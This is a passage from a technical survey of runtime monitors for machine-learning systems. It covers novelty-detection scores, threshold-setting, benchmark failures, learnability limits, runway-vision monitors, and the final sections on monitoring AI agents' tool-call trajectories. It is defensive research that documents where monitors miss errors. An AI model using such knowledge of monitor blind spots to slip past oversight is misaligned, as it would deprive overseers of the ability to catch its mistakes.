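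Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived because neither distance nor softmax scores establish whether an input came from a different source. They argue that distance measures whether the input's features are unusual, while softmax measures doubt about which known label applies. This is a fair description of the scores, but a score can still be useful if it usually correlates with novelty.

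### Reconstruction error

A third approach trains a separate model on familiar data alone and checks how well it can rebuild each new input. Flehmig and colleagues suggest a method of this kind, Lift, Map, Detect, for agents that process images. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into a picture over many small steps. Detection works as follows:

1. Hide part of the image.
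2. Have the diffusion model fill in the missing part.
3. Measure the distance between the original and the completed image.

The score is $S(x) = d(x, \hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ is the completed image and $d$ is the chosen distance. A model trained only on faces should fill the gap with something face-like, which will match a bedroom image poorly.

Scoring an input by how well a generator completes it needs no labels and no access to the monitored system's internals. But training the generator requires enough familiar data, and running it on every input is slow. The score also mixes novelty with difficulty. A blank wall is easy to complete even if the model has never seen one, while a cluttered but familiar scene is hard. Zhang and colleagues left generative methods out of their 2023 benchmark because they knew of none that had been shown to work at ImageNet scale, and because these methods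 were generally less competitive.

### Zero-shot detection with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with text to place both in a shared space, where a photograph of a cat lies close to the word "cat". A detector can use such a model with only the names of the familiar classes. This approach is called zero-shot because it requires no training on the familiar images.

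Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, set out the two main versions. Both start from the similarity between image $x$ and label $t$, which they exaggerate with a small temperature $\tau = 0.01$:

$$a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/\tau}$$

The first version, MCM, applies softmax to the familiar labels and takes the largest probability, so it shares the weakness of the original softmax score. The second, NegLabel, adds a list of negative labels, meaning names of things that are not familiar classes. It measures how much of the total similarity falls outside the familiar names:

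$$S(x) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{familiar}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{familiar}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{negative}} a(x,t)}$$

In a made-up case, the familiar classes are "cat" and "dog" and the image shows a fox. The image's similarity is 0.30 to "cat" and 0.28 to "dog", so MCM gives "cat" a probability of 0.88, which looks fairly safe. If the negative list includes "fox", with a similarity of 0.31, the familiar names get only 29% of the total probability, and the suspicion score is 0.71.

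The result depends heavily on the list. NegLabel draws its negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the familiar names, so it could well discard "fox". A later method, EOE, instead has a language model suggest things that someone might confuse with the familiar classes. Flehmig and colleagues mention another variant in which a language model expands the familiar names into related concepts.

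### What each score requires

| Score | Class labels | Access to the monitored model | Familiar data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Only those that trained the classifier | Output probabilities | None |
| Energy | Only those that trained the classifier | Logits | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Features | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | No | Features | Yes, kept in storage |
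| Reconstruction error | No | None | Yes, enough to train a generator |
| Zero-shot detection | Class names | None | None |

In their basic form, none of the six methods requires examples of unfamiliar data, but all need some familiar data to set the threshold.

The third column matters for agents built on a commercial language model, because the provider may not release logits or features. The operator could still run a separate model on the same inputs and measure distances in its feature space. This would show whether an input is unusual compared with earlier ones, but the agent may rely on different features.

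### The 95% convention

The usual way to set a threshold is to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With 1,000 held-out familiar examples, the designer sorts the scores and puts the threshold just above the 950th. *MM++* (2026), which proposes a detector combining several layers of a network, states the same rule as a probability. In the notation used here, it becomes

$$P\big(S(x) > \lambda \mid x \text{ is familiar}\big) = 0.05$$

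where $\lambda$ is the threshold. The detector therefore flags one familiar input in twenty by design. A system that receives 10,000 familiar inputs a day would produce about 500 alerts even if nothing new ever happened. Running one detector per data stream, as in the two-layer proposal, adds to the total. With three streams and independent errors, at least one detector would flag about 14% of entirely familiar moments.

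FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold. Liu and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positives, so accepting an unfamiliar input is a false positive. Suppose 100 unfamiliar inputs arrive among the 10,000 familiar ones and FPR95 is 33%, the average for the energy score above. The detector flags 67 of the unfamiliar inputs and 500 of the familiar ones, so about one alert in eight is correct.

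Zhang and colleagues instead treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The two versions of FPR95 measure different errors, so a reader can't compare figures across papers without checking which definition each paper uses. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the two classes are swapped and the score is reversed to match.

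### Benchmark results

OpenOOD, a benchmark maintained by Zhang and colleagues, pairs each familiar dataset with "near" and "far" unfamiliar ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the near sets contain other everyday objects, and the far sets include digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, the researchers found it hard to judge nearness across 1,000 classes, so they grouped the unfamiliar datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The gap in detector performance between near and far sets on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the datasets were grouped.

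These are the AUROC results for two standard networks of the ResNet family:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
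| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to each class, which reduces the influence of features that vary a lot in every class. ASH deletes most of the smaller feature values before computing an energy score.

No method is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of the six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance does best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain softmax on near out-of-distribution data for ImageNet. The energy score's advantage over softmax also disappears on near data. The study's best near result on ImageNet was 0.82, from ASH combined with a training method that distorts and mixes the images.

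The ranking also depends on the network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on the OpenOOD ImageNet benchmark for a Swin-T, a newer design based on transformers. The figures are false positive rates in percent, so lower is better:

| Method | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.9 | 61.2 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
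| Nearest neighbour | 87.4 | 59.3 | 31.9 | 51.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 84.1 | 51.1 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| ASH | 95.7 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| Vendi novelty score | 70.0 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 39.2 |

Relative Mahalanobis++ is the relative version with every feature vector scaled to the same length. The new Vendi score has the best average, but its error rate on SSB-hard is still 70%. ASH, which did best on the older network, has an average AUROC of 0.45 here, which is worse than guessing. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its method is not the best on every dataset and finds strong dataset-specific biases in several existing methods.

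Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test in September 2026. They started with 2,597 ImageNet validation photographs that an earlier relabelling project had failed to assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators confirmed that 655 of them show something outside those classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. Unlike most sets of unfamiliar images, these came through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style to tell them apart.

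The study combined eight classifiers with 21 detectors. The best combination, a network with 7 billion parameters and relative Mahalanobis++, still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. No combination in the study, including those with vision-language models, accepted less than 51%. These photographs had already fooled the people who checked the original labels, so the figures are a poor guide to performance on the average unfamiliar image. But they do show that neither a larger network nor a newer score has solved the problem of detecting unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones.

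None of these tests include images of familiar classes under changed conditions. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the familiar classes to the familiar side, most detectors lost more than 10 points of near AUROC on ImageNet, and softmax fell from 0.76 to 0.61. There is no settled view on whether such images should count as familiar. *MM++* counts the same three image collections as unfamiliar, so flagging a blurred dog would lower a detector's score in Zhang's evaluation and raise it in the *MM++* evaluation.

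### Choosing a threshold without knowing what will go wrong

Even when a detector has a good AUROC, someone must still choose its threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this choice depends on knowing the threat in advance. They built 24 monitors from three image datasets, two networks and four scores, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis distance. They tested each monitor on nine threats: three sets of new classes, three image distortions and three deliberate attacks. They judged the monitors by how well they rejected the classifier's wrong outputs and accepted its correct ones.

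For each threat, they chose the threshold using one of four collections of data:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the coming threat
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- all of these together

Familiar images alone can serve this purpose because the classifier gets some of them wrong, so the collection contains both kinds of output.

They also had to decide what makes a threshold good. Their first choice, the common F1 score, led the monitor to reject every test image in 116 of 864 experiments, because the numbers of right and wrong outputs were so unequal. They then tried F1 with the numbers evened out, and the geometric mean

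$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

where recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects and specificity is the share of right outputs that it accepts.

Examples of the threat the monitor would later face gave the best thresholds. Without them, using familiar data alone with the g-mean was the better choice overall. Adding examples of other threats tended to make the thresholds worse, apparently because those examples spread the scores so widely that the threshold was misplaced. Dang and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations, many of which had assumed knowledge of the threat, may have been too optimistic about how well monitors handle unforeseen threats.

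The g-mean threshold also beat the 95% rule on measures that balance the two kinds of error. Suppose the 95% rule, which accepts 95% of right outputs, catches 40% of wrong ones. Its g-mean is then 0.62. A lower threshold that accepts 80% of right outputs and catches 75% of wrong ones has a g-mean of 0.77, but it raises four times as many false alarms. The g-mean also doesn't reflect how rare failures are. For a system that seldom fails, the 95% rule might be more practical, and even its 5% false-alarm rate might be too high.

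Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, offer a partial answer. Many detectors have internal settings besides the final threshold, such as where to cut off large feature values, and developers normally tune them on some convenient unfamiliar dataset. Mondal and colleagues showed that this choice can change which detector comes out ahead. Their alternative creates unfamiliar data out of the familiar set:

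1. Pick a few classes at random and train a copy of the network without them.
2. Treat the missing classes as unfamiliar and the rest as familiar.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the settings that work best on average.
4. Use those settings with the original network, which has learned every class.

For detectors with many settings, the method reportedly gives consistent gains over tuning on random noise or slightly altered familiar images. For detectors with few settings, the results are similar. The method assumes that future unfamiliar inputs will resemble missing classes, which fits a new kind of animal better than images from a failing camera. It also requires training several copies of the network, which is feasible for an image classifier but hardly for a large language model.

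### Sensor readings over time

The results above may not carry over to sensor data, which industrial agents often read. The OpenOOD benchmarks consist of images, and the extensions planned in 2023 were to object detection, image segmentation and language. The two detection methods that Flehmig and colleagues describe in detail are also for images, although their worked example involves a pressure sensor.

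The same five steps can still apply. The designer cuts the stream into windows, for example the last 60 seconds, and scores each window as one input. Softmax and energy scores require a classifier that sorts the windows into classes, and CLIP-style models are not trained to match pressure curves with words. Distance and reconstruction scores transfer more easily. A designer can treat normal operation as a single class and compute each window's Mahalanobis distance from it, or search for the most similar past windows.

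Another common choice is forecast error. A model predicts the next reading $\hat{x}_t$ from recent ones, and the score is the size of the miss relative to the usual miss $\sigma$:

$$S(x_t) = \frac{|x_t - \hat{x}_t|}{\sigma}$$

If the model predicts 5.0 bar, is usually off by 0.1 and the sensor reads 5.4, the score is 4 because the error is four times its usual size. This method catches sudden jumps but can miss slow changes. If a faulty sensor drifts by 0.01 bar a minute, a model that predicts from the latest readings never makes a large error, yet after three hours the sensor is wrong by 1.8 bar. A score based on distance from past operation would rise once the readings left their normal range.

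Window length involves a similar compromise. A short window contains too little history to reveal a slow change, while a long one can dilute a brief spike and delay the alert.

Thresholds are harder to set for windows of sensor readings than for photographs, because neighbouring windows are nearly identical. If a 60-second window moves forward one second at a time, a single odd reading appears in 60 windows in a row and can set off a burst of alerts. The designer should hold out whole days of data to set the threshold, because randomly chosen windows would have near-copies in the fitting data and so score as more familiar than new windows will. Those days also have to include start-ups, cleaning and seasonal changes, or the detector will flag each of them as new.

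At one score per second, the 95% rule would flag about 180 windows an hour in normal operation. Accepting 99.9% of normal windows would reduce that to between three and four, but only one of 1,000 held-out windows would then score above the threshold, far too few to set it accurately. The higher threshold would also miss more unfamiliar readings.

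## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

An operator who receives a novelty alert needs to know whether the output is wrong, and a novelty detector does not measure that. Guérin and colleagues described the gap formally. Let $f$ be the model and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

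Any other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS). A perfect OMS monitor rejects exactly those inputs, whereas a perfect OOD monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$, the set of inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

The definition of $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ does not depend on $f$. If engineers train a better model on the same data, the perfect OOD monitor stays the same, but the perfect OMS monitor changes because the new model makes different mistakes.

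Guérin and colleagues treat out-of-distribution (OOD) and out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection as two ways of evaluating the same monitor. A tester can take one detector, such as Mahalanobis distance, and compare its flags with novelty labels or with the classifier's errors. They argue that a monitor should detect errors, and that novelty is a proxy based on the belief that a network correctly classifies whatever its training data cover.

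### How novelty and error come apart

A perfect OOD monitor rejects all unfamiliar inputs, including any that the model answers correctly because it has generalised, and this makes the system less available. It also accepts all familiar inputs, including any that the model gets wrong, which makes the system less safe.

Suppose a model processes 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
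|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 100 unfamiliar inputs. This catches 40 of the 85 errors, and the other 60 flags fall on correct outputs. The detector's AUROC is 1 for detecting novelty but about 0.70 for detecting errors (counting ties as half). The error rate among accepted outputs is 5%, down from 8.5% without a monitor. Better novelty detection cannot lower this rate further, because the detector already identifies every unfamiliar input without false alarms on familiar ones.

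The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches is

$$\frac{\pi e_u}{\pi e_u + (1-\pi)\, e_f}$$

where $\pi$ is the proportion of unfamiliar inputs, and $e_u$ and $e_f$ are the error rates on unfamiliar and familiar inputs. Flehmig and colleagues' assumption of flawless development amounts to setting $e_f$ to zero, and the detector then catches every error. With $e_f$ at 5%, the result depends on how common novelty is. If all 100 unfamiliar inputs belonged to new classes, the model would get all of them wrong, and the detector would catch 100 of 145 errors, or 69%. If only 10 inputs in 1,000 belonged to new classes, it would catch about 17%.

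### Where unfamiliar begins

The calculation assumes that someone can sort inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues show how hard this is by brightening the test images of CIFAR-10 in steps and recording the accuracy of a standard network:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 94% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 38% |

Accuracy falls steadily, with no obvious point at which the images become out-of-distribution. If a tester sets the threshold just after the originals, a perfect detector rejects every image at factor 2, even though the model gets four in five of them right. If the tester sets it after factor 2, the detector accepts all of those images, including the one in five that the model gets wrong.

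New classes are easier to define, since a picture of a dinosaur is clearly outside CIFAR-10's ten categories. But a heavily distorted photograph of a dog may no longer belong in the class "dog". Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary test images almost never lie geometrically between the training images, so a model has to extrapolate even on data considered familiar.

One definition with a clear boundary counts a set of images as OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit the user chooses. With a limit of 75%, the boundary in the brightness example lies between factors 2 and 3. But this definition depends on the model and applies only to whole sets, so it could help an operator notice a decline over several weeks but not judge a single image.

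### How many errors a perfect detector would catch

To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues used three image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar test images, and three contained images altered by deliberate attacks. They tested each of the 27 pairs with two networks, for a total of 54 cases.

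The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. On the sets with new classes, the median share of the model's errors that it caught was below 93%. The share was lower for distorted and attacked images. Every flag on an image from a new class was justified, but many flags on distorted or attacked images rejected correct answers.

The figure for new classes is probably higher than it would be in operation. By the formula above, a perfect detector catches a smaller share of errors when new classes are rarer, and they will usually be rarer in operation than in a test set built to contain them.

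The researchers also compared six real monitors, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching errors or on detecting novel inputs. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not show the same advantage at detecting novelty. A designer who chooses a monitor by its novelty score could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

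A monitor meant to catch wrong outputs may work slightly better if it is fitted only to training images that the network classifies correctly. Designers usually fit monitors to all the training data, including images the network still gets wrong after training. One of the networks Guérin and colleagues tested misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they left such images out while fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision (the share of flags that were justified) barely changed.

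### Why the usual scores miss novelty too

Guérin and colleagues ask what would follow from perfect novelty detection. Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores cannot get there, because feature distance and label uncertainty are different quantities from novelty. Besides the overlapping cats and dogs described earlier, they give several cases where uncertainty misleads:

- Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from more than one class. They are familiar images, but the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Uncertainty scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.
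- On pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, classifiers were about as confident as on familiar images. Detection was close to chance.
- A language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs (Multi-NLI) had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, uncertainty scores accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other collections, SNLI and QNLI.

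These cases count against the scores as novelty detectors, but some may not count against them as error detectors. A classifier may well choose the wrong label for a photograph with several objects, so a flag on it could be useful. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, and the model may answer many of its examples correctly. Doubt about the label is a poor measure of novelty but a more natural measure of likely error. This may help explain why several studies cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) found that methods optimised for OOD detection generally do less well at detecting failures.

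Li and colleagues tested twelve networks, the largest of them pretrained on internet-scale data. Detection improved with network size, but slowly. With the largest network, even a linear classifier trained on features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on new classes that resembled ImageNet's. The best practical detector did even worse, partly because of the irrelevant features described earlier.

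Designers can train a classifier on unfamiliar images, teaching it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from natural photographs. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, because the classifier had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of images, including some it would otherwise have recognised. The method is therefore a poor choice for a system meant to make fewer errors, unless new classes are common.

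A designer can add an "other" category to a classifier for inputs that fit none of its main classes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly labeled bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The method works if the designer can predict what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

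Another approach estimates uncertainty about which model best fits the training data, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much their answers disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

**Modelling the familiar data.** A generative model can estimate how probable an input is among familiar data, written $p(x)$. A detector would ideally use the probability that the input is unfamiliar, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

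$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and $p(x)$ supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a detector has a perfect model of the familiar values and flags the least probable ones, its AUROC works out at about 0.86. It wrongly flags values such as −3, which are rare among familiar data but far rarer among unfamiliar data. A bad model centred far below zero would flag only high values, and its AUROC would be about 0.92. Modelling the familiar data better made detection worse.

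For mild changes, such as scans from another hospital, Li and colleagues think it is often better to build a model that handles them than to detect them. Where detection is the goal, they call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is difficult because the designer has no sample from that distribution.

### When novelty detection cannot be learned

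In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out what this missing sample implies for any algorithm. They consider pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. The algorithm sees $n$ examples $S$ from the familiar distribution only, and must choose a detector $h$ from some set $\mathcal{H}$. Detection is learnable over a collection of pairs if a single algorithm $A$ satisfies

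$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every pair $D$ in the collection. Here $R_D(h)$ is the detector's average loss on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In words, with enough familiar examples the algorithm must come as close as anyone likes to the best detector in the set, whichever pair it faces.

If the collection contains all possible pairs and the algorithm has at least two different detectors to choose between, detection is not learnable. This is because the two distributions in a pair can overlap, so the same input can come from either one. In the temperature example from earlier, a reading of 30 could be an ordinary Celsius value or a misplaced Fahrenheit one.

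Fang and colleagues express the obstacle as a condition that any learnable case must meet. With $\alpha$ as the proportion of unfamiliar inputs,

$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}_D(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}_D(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}_D(h)$$

Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar inputs fall in a shared region where they look alike. The right-hand side is zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs. But a single detector has to either accept or reject the inputs in the shared region, so when half of all inputs are unfamiliar, it gets at least 5% of all inputs wrong. The better choice depends on $\alpha$, and the training data contain no information about $\alpha$.

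Ruling out overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping pairs if three conditions hold:

- The set of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a standard limit on how many patterns of acceptance and rejection it can produce.
- For every input, at least one detector in the set would reject it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.

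For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection over all non-overlapping pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel takes a limited number of values, but the number of possible images is enormous, and the guarantee applies only as the number of training examples grows without limit.

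Detection can still be learnable when there are only finitely many familiar distributions to consider, subject to a further condition. It can also be learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. But the theorems rule out any single algorithm that works everywhere. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so giving up a fixed threshold does not avoid the problem.

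Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and made the positive ones more useful. They let the algorithm use any detector and set no common limit on the number of examples it needs for each pair. Non-overlap alone was still not enough, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs.

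This changes if every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples cover more of the familiar distribution. This is nearest-neighbour detection with $k = 1$. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmark data have convenient properties like this separation.

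The designer still has to know $\tau$ and find a representation in which the gap exists. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no such gap between its representations of cats and dogs. All these theorems also concern the worst pair in a collection, so they do not predict how well a particular detector will work on a particular data stream.

### The case for watching novelty anyway

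In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call the model scope "purely theoretical", because identifying it requires correct answers that a monitor in service does not have. Errors are easy to count, as Guérin and colleagues say, but only on labelled test data. An operator has the input, the output and a record of earlier inputs, and can estimate novelty from these.

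Testers can judge monitors by the errors they catch, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, and designers can still use novelty as a signal if it catches some of those errors. A conventional classifier is certain to be wrong about a new class, so correctly flagging an input from one always catches an error. A detector that examines only the input can also block it before the model runs, and it doesn't rely on the model's internal workings, which an unfamiliar input may disturb.

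Caution is also a reason to reject unfamiliar inputs. Researchers know that the network is 80% accurate at brightness factor 2 and 38% accurate at factor 4 because they have the labels. An operator who sees a new kind of image has no labels for it, and so cannot tell whether the network will be mostly right or mostly wrong. Rejecting the image may turn out to have been unnecessary, but the operator could not have known that at the time.

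A system can also use both signals. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave each input a familiarity score and a confidence score, and accepted an answer only if each score passed its own threshold. In the example of 1,000 inputs, a perfect OOD detector catches 40 errors. If a confidence check then caught 27 of the 45 errors on familiar inputs, the total would rise to 67 of 85, but there would also be some extra false alarms.

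One of their comparisons shows why it matters to test the detection of unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers together. A training method called CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, slightly improved a network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and made it better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar. But the network's confidence became worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Ordinary training did better on a measure that covers both tasks.

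Adding a novelty score to softmax confidence helped noticeably when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, but only marginally when they were similar. The gain could not be negative, because the measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, and a threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect. The small gain on similar images is therefore close to the most that the tested scores could add.

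### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested how novelty and error monitors work together on a vision system that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They assigned each monitor a different kind of threat:

1. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside its written operating conditions. It uses six measurements, including distance along the approach, roll and pitch.
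2. The OOD monitor computes four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It flags the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The OMS monitor runs after the model has processed the image and looks for unusual internal features.

The training data came from a public set of 12,212 synthetic images, of which the researchers kept only the 64% that were inside the ODD. They then tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, marked something else as a runway or outlined the runway too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the model failed on 20.2% of the images.

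The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from them, is the proportion of flags that marked real errors.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Justified flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
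| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, and Dario and colleagues emphasise that each monitor catches errors the others miss. But the system also rejects 41% of all images, most of which the model had handled correctly.

The last column shows that the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at picking out errors, since flagging images at random would have been right 20% of the time. The model still failed on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted. With the OMS monitor alone, which rejected only about one image in ten, it failed on 18.1% of accepted images. Most of the reduction in missed errors came from using the model on fewer images. The OOD monitor was deliberately simple, to illustrate the principle, and a more sophisticated one might do better.

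In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. Four of the fifteen results show the range, again as percentages of all images:

| Corruption | Model errors | Caught by OOD monitor | Correct images it rejected | Caught by OMS monitor | Correct images it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severe | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
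| Brightness, medium | 45.1 | 44.6 | 53.7 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| Fog, severe | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

Under severe noise, the OOD monitor rejected every image, which was the right policy because the model failed on four in five. In severe fog, it rejected 95% of the images because it detected the fog, even though the model handled 71% correctly. Under medium frosted blur, it missed most of the model's errors, presumably because the blur changed the four image properties too little.

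The fog result also shows that whether a flag is needless depends on what the monitor is for. The written ODD requires clear daylight and no adverse weather, but the ODD monitor could not enforce this because the data included no weather records. Under these rules, the system should have rejected every foggy image, even those the model got right.

The OMS monitor did badly on corrupted images. Under severe noise, it flagged 46% of the images that the model got right and only 6% of those the model got wrong. This is probably because the monitor examines the features of each runway the model detects, so it has little to examine when the model detects none. The result supports running an OOD monitor first. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

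### Agents have no fixed scope

The definition of model scope applies only to models that give one answer to each input. An agent may succeed on a task in one run and fail in the next, so the task is neither inside nor outside its scope. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, any monitor that uses only the task as input has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

An unfamiliar input is a weaker sign of error when the agent has ways to handle it. For example, an agent that receives an invoice in an unknown currency can look up the exchange rate, ask someone or decline to pay. Flagging the currency may therefore be unnecessary.

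An output can also be wrong when the input is familiar. Serval's model kept counting from a wrong total while reading ordinary ledger records, so a detector that compared each new record with earlier ones would have had nothing to flag.

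## Monitoring an agent's steps while it works

A monitor can read an agent's trajectory, the record of its observations, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. In Serval's ledger test, a monitor that compared each count with the previous one would have caught the jump of ten immediately, because a running count should always rise by one. Most of an agent's work doesn't follow such a simple rule, so the monitor needs some other description of a correct run.

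### What to compare a run with

The designer of an image classifier can fit an out-of-distribution detector to the training images. Most agents, however, run on a large language model, whose training data are vast and usually undisclosed. Even a deployer with access to those data would learn little from comparing inputs with them, because almost any invoice or error message resembles something on the public web, whether or not the agent can handle it correctly.

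The deployer can choose a narrower reference instead:

| Reference | What a flag means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Validated tasks, on which developers tested the agent | Nobody has tested the agent on a task like this | Two tasks can be worded alike but differ in substance |
| Approved runs, which someone judged to be sound | The agent is working in an unusual way | A new but valid method raises a false alarm |
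| A written operating domain: permitted tasks, tools, data and limits | The agent is outside its permitted conditions | It covers only what its writers foresaw and a program can check |

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a reference from approved runs. Its example is an agent that directs clinic patients to the right department. The agent calls two tools to extract and analyse the symptoms, then others to suggest departments. TraceAegis learns the usual order of these calls from logs of past tool calls, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a deployer often can't obtain. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may call orthopaedics before or after psychiatry, and the reference has to allow both. The system mainly targets attacks, so its test results are weak evidence about ordinary faults.

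*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) recommends a written reference called a bounded-autonomy specification. This is difficult because many goals are partial and depend on context. A program can easily enforce a limit on payment size, but not an instruction to "escalate appropriately".

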